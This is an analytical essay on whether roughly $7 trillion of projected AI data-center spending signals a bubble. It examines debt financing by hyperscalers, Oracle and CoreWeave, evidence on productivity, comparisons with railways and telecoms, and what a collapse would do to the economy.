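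Mills writes that debt now funds a third of AI capex, which is probably closer to the truth for the big technology companies. But that number comes from an article about a Goldman Sachs prediction for 2027, so it does not describe current borrowing.

JPMorgan's estimate has moved in the same direction. Its November 2026 update, according to 央广网, puts the cost of 151 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 through 2031 at $7 trillion. (This is separate from the other $7 trillion figures and covers different years from McKinsey's.) JPMorgan expects $2.9 trillion of that to be equity, mostly from companies' own cash flow. The remaining $4.1 trillion, or 59 percent, would presumably be debt. The bank had raised its total by $1.5 trillion since June without raising the amount to be borrowed. It also warned that the bond market was close to the limit of what it could absorb.

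### How much more the strongest companies can borrow

In August, JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). Four weeks later, Stephanie Aliaga of the bank's asset-management arm cited $1.5 trillion for six of them, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). She argued that these companies have much less debt for their size than the average high-grade borrower, and that debt suits a data center that will operate for five, ten or more years. Microsoft had not sold a bond since 2017.

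Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar case in October. He told investors that the company could fund its plan and that the plan would permanently raise its free cash flow, according to Wallstreetcn.

Whether $1.5 trillion is enough depends mainly on when capex stops growing. Suppose the hyperscalers' operating cash flow is $900 billion in 2027 and grows 20 percent a year, while their capex is $1.2 trillion.

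| | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex stays level in 2028 | $300 billion | $120 billion | $420 billion |
| Capex grows 50 percent in 2028 | $300 billion | $720 billion | $1.02 trillion |

In the first case, operating cash flow overtakes capex in 2029 and the companies have used less than a third of their borrowing room. In the second, they have used two-thirds of it in two years and still have a large gap between operating cash flow and capex. Both cases leave out dividends, share buybacks and existing debt that falls due.

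JPMorgan's November forecast is closer to the first case. The bank expects quarterly capex growth to slow sharply or stop by early 2028, and Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by only 12 percent that year. These forecasts make the hyperscalers' finances look manageable, but they are less favorable for Nvidia and its suppliers.

The estimates of borrowing room deserve some caution because JPMorgan earns fees from arranging debt, and a company's capacity to take on debt doesn't guarantee that investors will lend to it. Many bond funds limit how much they hold from one company or industry, so an investor who thinks Meta is certain to repay may still decline to buy more of its bonds. By September, bonds of the six hyperscalers made up about 5 percent of the American high-grade index, twice their share two years before.

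### Oracle, CoreWeave and single-tenant developers

A large loss on AI equipment would hurt Alphabet without endangering it. If half of the $160 billion in assets it bought over the past year became worthless, the loss would equal less than six months of its operating cash flow. It could cut capex, keep selling advertisements and repay its lenders.

A developer with one data center and one tenant has no such cushion. Suppose it owns a $10 billion site that brings in $1 billion a year after running costs, and has borrowed $8.5 billion at 7 percent over 20 years. Its debt payments are about $800 million a year. If the tenant fails and a new one pays less, leaving only $700 million a year after running costs, the developer cannot pay its lenders in full, even though the data center is busy and earns more than it costs to run. This is unlikely if the tenant is Microsoft, but the risk is considerable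 if it is an unprofitable AI company.

Oracle is between these cases because it has a large software business but also depends on its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Four of the seven new high-grade project financings that JPMorgan identified in August were for data centers that Oracle was developing with OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the developer, and the developer pays the lenders. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the sites it had leased.

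Lenders have noticed this risk. The rating agency S&P Global downgraded Oracle's debt in the summer of 2026, and investors demanded almost as much extra interest on its bonds as on junk bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit. JPMorgan still recommended Oracle's bonds because it considered them good value compared with those of other hyperscalers.

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, depends even more on continued lending. In October, a sell-off pushed the yield on its debt above 15 percent. The yield is the annual return to someone who buys the debt at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave's payments on existing fixed-rate bonds do not change, but new borrowing would cost roughly that much. In the earlier example of a $100 server that lasts five years, increasing the required return from 10 to 15 percent raises the yearly charge from $26.38 to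 $29.83. A competitor that borrows at 5 percent needs only $23.10. CoreWeave therefore has to charge more than Microsoft or Amazon for the same computing, or accept a smaller profit.

Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Some may be bought, in which case their lenders could still recover everything.

### Lenders in the autumn of 2026

Bond investors showed the first, mild signs of fatigue in the summer. After another $75 billion of bonds came to market in June and July, the extra interest investors wanted from some hyperscalers rose by about 0.15 percentage points, though part of the increase had reversed by early August. An extra 0.15 percentage points on $317 billion of bonds costs less than $500 million a year. By early September, yields on US government bonds were also at their highest since 2008, which makes borrowing more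 expensive for everyone.

Mills describes a more serious change in the October article, whose headline says the debt-funded boom "is cracking". Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the Financial Times. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit, and other banks were trying to avoid having too much money in one industry. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-center campus had fallen to stressed prices, a sign that investors doubted they would be repaid in full. Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale that was meant to value it at more than $30 billion.

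The fall in debt sales is less alarming than it looks, because June's sales were unusually high. Nvidia alone sold $25 billion of bonds and received $85 billion of orders. Large companies can also choose when to borrow, and JPMorgan predicted in August that Meta would wait until after its third-quarter results. The trouble at CoreWeave and the Oracle campus is stronger evidence of financing strain, since neither can easily wait for better terms.

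Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in late trading after its October results, as investors worried about how much cash it was using, according to D'Innocenzio. Alphabet's shares also dropped sharply after it reported negative free cash flow, although *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) shows that its cloud business was growing at its fastest year-over-year rate ever.

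Conditions seem to have improved for the strongest borrowers by late November. JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 bond sales was then $51 billion higher than in August, which suggests investors were still buying. Anthropic also completed its record share sale. Its free cash flow was positive in the third quarter, which made it a better risk.

There is little evidence that weaker borrowers can carry the spending. CoreWeave's shares recovered after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in its support, but Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and benefits if it survives. Lenders appear to be separating good risks from bad ones. That is healthier than lending to everybody, but it puts the most pressure on companies that cannot finish their projects without new loans.

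### How losses could spread

Place (2026) warns in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* (American Banker) that banks have lent enormous sums to companies that build AI infrastructure, and that the banks' losses could spread to the rest of the economy. For example, suppose a bank must have $1 of its owners' money for every $10 it lends. If it loses $1 billion on data centers and cannot replace the money, it must lend $10 billion less, and some of the borrowers it turns away will have nothing to do with AI.

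Losses on bonds would fall on more investors, and each would lose less. If the six hyperscalers' bonds lost a tenth of their value, a fund that tracks the high-grade index would lose about 0.5 percent. The Miami Herald, using a broader count, puts AI-related debt at 15 percent of all corporate bonds, which would triple the loss to about 1.5 percent. Pension savers would notice either loss, but neither would normally make a fund fail. The danger is greater when the investor has also borrowed, because a small fall in value can then force it to sell.

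A halt in new lending could do more damage than losses on old loans. Data centers take years to build, and developers raise much of the money in advance. According to 央广网, a good deal of the borrowing in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. If lenders withdrew in 2027, construction would therefore continue for a while on money already raised. New data centers would keep opening and competing for customers while their owners found it harder to refinance their loans.

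## Judging whether the figure supports a warning of a bubble

The $7 trillion figure supports only one of the four premises in The Wall Street Journal's reported argument. The table lists the premises and the evidence each one needs.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What the $7 trillion figure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will spend about $7 trillion | Demand forecasts, company plans and actual spending | It is one of the forecasts |
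| Productivity may not justify the cost | Output per hour with and without AI, and when any gains arrive | The cost that the gains must cover |
| Borrowing pays for much of it | Companies' cash flow and debts | Nothing |
| A collapse would hurt the economy and lenders | The size of the losses and who bears them | A rough sense of scale |

Spending is on course to reach $7 trillion, and debt is already a serious problem for the weaker companies, though not for the strongest. The premises about productivity and the effects of a collapse are harder to establish. The passage that RIA Novosti quotes begins by predicting, without qualification, that the bubble will one day burst and pull the whole market down. That claim would need strong evidence. The warning about the $7 trillion is more cautious, because it applies only if productivity growth does not justify the cost. A fair chance of disappointing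 productivity would justify the warning, but not the prediction.

### What AI has done for productivity

Most companies have not yet noticed any effect from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69 percent of their firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even if every firm without AI reported no effect, about 85 percent of the firms using it did too.

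The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people, and that half would benefit the wider economy only if the displaced workers found other jobs.

A gain of 1.4 percent would not quite justify the build-out. Applied to world output of roughly $110 trillion a year, it comes to about $1.5 trillion. The worked example requires about $2.2 trillion in yearly AI revenue, so the gain would fall short even if AI suppliers kept all of it. The $1.5 trillion estimate is also generous, because it applies the expectations of executives in four rich countries to the whole world. On the other hand, consumers also pay for AI, and the gains could keep growing after three years.

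The survey is limited because it records executives' impressions rather than measured output, and because it appeared in February 2026, before most of that year's growth in business spending on AI. Executives also used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If that work would otherwise have taken two hours, AI saved them half an hour, or a little over 1 percent of a 40-hour week.

This arithmetic also explains how AI can greatly speed up a task without helping the company much. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The next bubble to pop* (2026), Andrew Fillat, who worked in technology venture capital, and the physician Henry Miller write that programmers and customer service staff often work faster with AI, but that many companies struggle to tell whether this raises profits. The piece doesn't report an experiment, but the difficulty is real. A programmer who spends a quarter of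 the week writing code, and does it twice as fast with AI, frees an eighth of the week, and the company gains only if the programmer does something useful with that time.

Many companies have not got that far. Executives told Peck (2026), for *AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios article, that most businesses have given workers AI tools without figuring out what to do next. Yicai cites a report by the consulting firm Marsh, based on a survey of more than 4,500 personnel and risk specialists in 26 markets, which blames companies for attaching AI to existing jobs instead of redesigning the work. Enthusiasm at the top does not seem to help. Mark Ma reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. (The 90 percent in the headline matches the result from Yotzov and colleagues, so it is probably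 not a second survey.)

National statistics do not settle whether the $7 trillion figure supports a warning of a bubble. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but its effects are not clear in aggregate data. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October Torsten Slok of Apollo saw no sign of faster productivity growth and no financial benefit for American companies outside the technology industry.

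But the 1.4 percent productivity gain that executives expect over three years would be hard to see, because it amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in the economy can easily hide. For the same reason, a good year for productivity would not prove that AI was responsible. The investor Paul Kedrosky told the journalist Derek Thompson in 2026 that productivity might seem to be rising for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

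### Whether the gains arrive in time

Slow progress so far is what we would expect from economic history. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who worked on the executive survey, told Yicai that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no visible effect on the economy in their first five years. Major technologies usually take more than ten years to have one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect the same of AI. They consider it transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They contrast this with the view, common among AI chief executives, that AI will compress a century of progress into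 a few years. According to Gizmodo, the economist Jason Furman expects businesses to work out perhaps one use for AI a year and to test it repeatedly before they rely on it.

The delay matters much more to data center owners than to everyone else. Ten years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2032, but a company that buys an accelerator in 2026 and uses it for five years will retire it in 2031. AI could therefore transform the economy on the usual schedule but too late to repay much of the current spending.

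Customer spending is the best evidence against such a long delay. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, which is hard to explain if they get nothing for it. Some of that money may be for trials that companies will later abandon, but AI seems to be spreading faster than the executive survey suggests.

### Gains to society and returns to investors

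The Journal's condition concerns productivity, but data-center owners repay their lenders out of revenue, so lenders can lose money even when productivity gains more than justify the spending. Suppose a data center costs $100 to build and run over its life, and its customers produce $150 more because of it. If competition keeps the owner from charging them more than $70 in total, society is $50 better off but the investors lose $30. If the owner had borrowed $85 of the cost, the lender would bear half of that loss, even before interest.

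Something similar happened in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Furman and the economist Jared Bernstein, Krugman (2026) recalls that the internet became a major technology, but the companies that spent heavily on it captured little of the gain.

Furman thinks AI developers may have the same trouble. Google's search engine and Facebook came to dominate because so many people used them, but a customer can easily move from one AI model to another. Furman says that Anthropic's Claude will even suggest ChatGPT to a customer with high bills and explain how to switch. He also says that most people do not need the newest model. Fillat and Miller also expect cheaper models to limit what developers can charge.

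The owners of data centers will probably feel the same pressure on prices once computing is no longer scarce.

Investors can also profit from AI without the economy becoming more productive. If Meta uses AI to win advertising from a competitor, Meta's investors gain at the expense of the competitor's, but the economy may produce no more than before. A productivity figure is therefore useful for judging whether AI benefits the economy, but a poor guide to whether investors and lenders will get their money back.

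### Comparing the boom with railways and telecoms

Bubbles have often formed around technologies that worked. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, compares AI with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real breakthrough but attracted more money than the eventual returns justified.

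Expressing spending as a share of output makes it easier to compare booms in different centuries. Every row of the table but the last uses world output of about $110 trillion and American output of about $31 trillion. The last row is based on the assumption that world output grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

| Data-center spending | Amount a year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| World, McKinsey's average for 2025 to 2030 | $1.1 trillion | 1.0% |
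| World, estimate for 2026 | $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| United States, McKinsey's average for 2025 to 2030 | $450 billion | 1.5% |
| United States, 40 to 50 percent of the 2026 estimate | $0.4 trillion to $0.65 trillion | 1.3% to 2.1% |
| World in 2030, Dell'Oro's forecast | more than $3 trillion | a little over 2% |

In a December 2025 interview (Krugman 2025, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*), Kedrosky ranked the boom well above the 1990s telecom bubble and between rural electrification and rearmament for the Second World War. He said it was still smaller than the 19th-century railways but heading toward a similar size. He also mentioned a figure of about 14 percent, apparently a share of business investment, since 14 percent of American output would be more than $4 trillion. This is an investor's rough comparison, not an economic historian's estimate, and it is a year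 old. The four largest hyperscalers' capex will have risen by about three-quarters in that time.

Kedrosky's list is a reason not to infer a bubble from the size of the investment. The telecom boom was the smallest on the list and ended in a crash. Rural electrification and rearmament were larger, but the American government paid for or financed much of both, and neither ended with investors selling off overpriced shares. Size is a better guide to how much damage a failure would do than to how likely one is.

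A failure would also leave different assets behind. Trains used the track built during the railway bubble for generations. Fiber-optic cable outlived many of the telecom companies that laid it and later carried ordinary internet traffic. If demand comes five years late, a cable that lasts 25 years still has 20 years of use left, while an accelerator that lasts five years has none.

In McKinsey's breakdown, a little over a third of the AI spending is for buildings, power and cooling, which might serve a later owner for decades. A Duke University article on the economic risks of AI similarly argues that the clean power that technology companies are helping to develop would probably survive a bust.

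If companies stopped buying accelerators in a slump, the surplus would wear out within about five years, and rents could recover. A surplus of cable can hold prices down for much longer. The faster recovery would help companies with the money to wait for it, but not a developer whose loan payments are due every month.

### Whether there is a bubble now

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, changed his mind during 2026. He looks for four signs of a stock-market bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, companies selling new shares, and inflows of new money. In January he saw every sign except companies selling new shares. They were still buying back their own, and he treats their executives as well-informed investors who would sell if prices were too high. He told Fortune that perhaps he should say there was no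 bubble "*yet*" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*).

By November, Lamont saw all four signs and put the chance that the American stock market was in an AI bubble at 70 percent. According to his figures, reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November, after buying back a net $69 billion the year before. SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of this because Lamont's method counts the company's whole market value when it went public in June. Without SpaceX, the total was $192 billion.

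The seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, issued a net $276 billion in shares. The rest of the market, apart from SpaceX, must therefore have bought back about $84 billion more than it issued. The selling is concentrated in a few companies, several of which are paying for data centers. Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares to fund its AI spending.

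Share sales are hard to interpret as a sign of a bubble. Executives may be selling because they think prices are too high or because they need money for construction, and Lamont told Fortune that it could be both. He also said the market was possibly overvalued, but not absurdly so. By his measure, net issuance is 3.1 percent of the market's value, less than at the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Meanwhile, Bank of America's November survey found that fund managers had made their largest one-month cut in technology holdings since 2006.

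Lamont said a successful share sale by Anthropic and a wave of smaller ones, perhaps five a week, would help convince him fully that there is a bubble. Anthropic completed its sale the next day, but Fortune reported on 20 November that AI shares were falling. None of Lamont's signs depends on how much the world will spend on data centers by 2030.

A study from London Business School and the University of Cambridge puts the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 as high as 97 percent. That is the highest of the study's range of estimates, according to The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, the researchers used a language model to score 170 years of articles from The Economist for signs of speculation. About 468,000 of the roughly 796,000 articles discussed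 financial markets. The resulting index reached 94 percent before the dot-com crash, but the researchers also found that the press often warns of bubbles that never burst. The index is also a poor check on the Journal's warning because it measures how journalists write about markets, and journalists read each other's work.

Bernstein told Krugman that AI is probably a bubble because hyperscalers and AI developers are spending far more than plausible earnings could justify. He said borrowing has made him more worried than he was a year ago, though he still expects AI to raise productivity significantly. His argument is the closest to the Journal's, and it depends on a revenue forecast as well as the spending.

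#### Earnings and share prices

Those who doubt there is a bubble point out that technology companies' profits have risen along with their share prices. Investors usually judge a share by its price-earnings ratio, the price divided by a year's profit per share. O'Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, notes that American technology profits have grown so fast that these ratios have fallen even as prices rose. The day after the Journal's warning became public, Goldman Sachs's chief global equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, saw no sign of a valuation bubble but thought there might be an earnings bubble, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*.

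The way chip purchases are accounted for could inflate earnings during the build-out, so a low price-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the profits will last. Suppose a chip maker sells a cloud company $100 of accelerators and makes $60 of profit on them. The cloud company spreads the cost over five years and deducts only $20 in the first. Together, the two companies report $40 more profit that year before any customer has paid to use the chips. If purchases then stop, the chip maker's $60 disappears, but the cloud company must keep deducting $20 a year.

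Furman gives two better reasons for doubt. He called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares have since risen by about 2,000 percent, so even a crash would probably not prove him right. He also thinks a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. If a company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $20 trillion and is otherwise worthless, its shares are worth about $2 trillion today. But lenders get back no more than the loan and its interest however well the company does, so a bank that has lent money to build Anthropic's data centers may have made a terrible bet even if buying the company's shares makes sense.

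#### A series of smaller bubbles

The strategist Dhaval Joshi thinks there are many AI bubbles, which grow and burst in turn as investors change their minds about who will profit. *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes three. Software shares rose because AI seemed a useful tool, then crashed when AI agents began to threaten software subscriptions. Silver nearly tripled in price on hopes of demand from data centers, until investors realized that other metals also conduct electricity well. Semiconductor shares rose on the belief that chip makers could charge almost anything, and Joshi thinks they have further to fall.

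Joshi argues that the crashes he describes are too large and too fast to be markets simply correcting mistakes. His view resembles the Journal's account of small technology bubbles that burst without serious harm, and it explains why shares in one industry can collapse while the whole market keeps rising. Kedrosky also expects a series of crashes, but he considers AI one of the five or so largest investment bubbles in history.

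Joshi's account is more convincing for shares than for the $7 trillion build-out. His examples are prices, which can fall and recover within months, but money already spent on a half-built data center can't be moved to next year's favorite investment, and the loan for it may last 20 years. He also recognizes that the bubbles could burst together. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, he names higher interest rates and a recession as possible causes, and expects AI capital spending to peak by the middle of 2027. Amazon's plan to spend considerably more in 2027 makes such an early peak less likely.

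### What a collapse would do to the economy

US Treasury staff analysts think an AI collapse would slow the economy more than crash it. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* (July 2026) describes their draft report for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chair of the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators. The analysts found that AI companies are more deeply tied into the economy than the dot-com companies were, and that much of the financial system now depends on AI meeting expectations for productivity and profit. If AI fell short, they expect that companies would cut back, investors would lose confidence and growth would slow. They expect the immediate crash would be milder than in the early 2000s, partly because many leading AI companies are mature and profitable and have healthier finances.

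A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the draft's findings as unvetted and said they did not represent the department's views. The official position is that AI will drive a new "Golden Age". The draft shows that government economists take the risk seriously, but it had not received formal approval and is not an official forecast.

Krugman remembers bars showing financial news during the dot-com boom. He sees no such public craze for AI investment, which makes him less sure that this is a bubble. The analysts also found that fewer ordinary people have invested in AI, but they concluded that more of the losses would therefore fall on large institutions that the financial system depends on.

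Falling share prices would probably reduce spending more than the halt in construction would. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in wealth would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of American output. He thinks that would slow growth considerably but probably not push a healthy economy into recession.

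A cut in data center spending would directly reduce American output by less than the amount of the cut, because much of the spending goes to imported hardware. Kedrosky told Thompson that AI investment accounts for 50 to 80 percent of American economic growth, depending on the quarter and the data. But a server that an American company imports for $100 adds $100 to investment and subtracts $100 as an import, so it adds nothing to output. If the country spends $500 billion a year on data centers and cuts that in half, about $150 billion of the $250 billion cut is hardware, nearly all of it imported, so American output falls directly by around $100 billion, or 0.3 percent.

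This loss and Bivens's estimate together come to about 1 percent of output, which could cause a recession if the economy were already weak. The total does not include jobs lost when builders and consumers spend less, or the effect of lenders refusing credit to other businesses.
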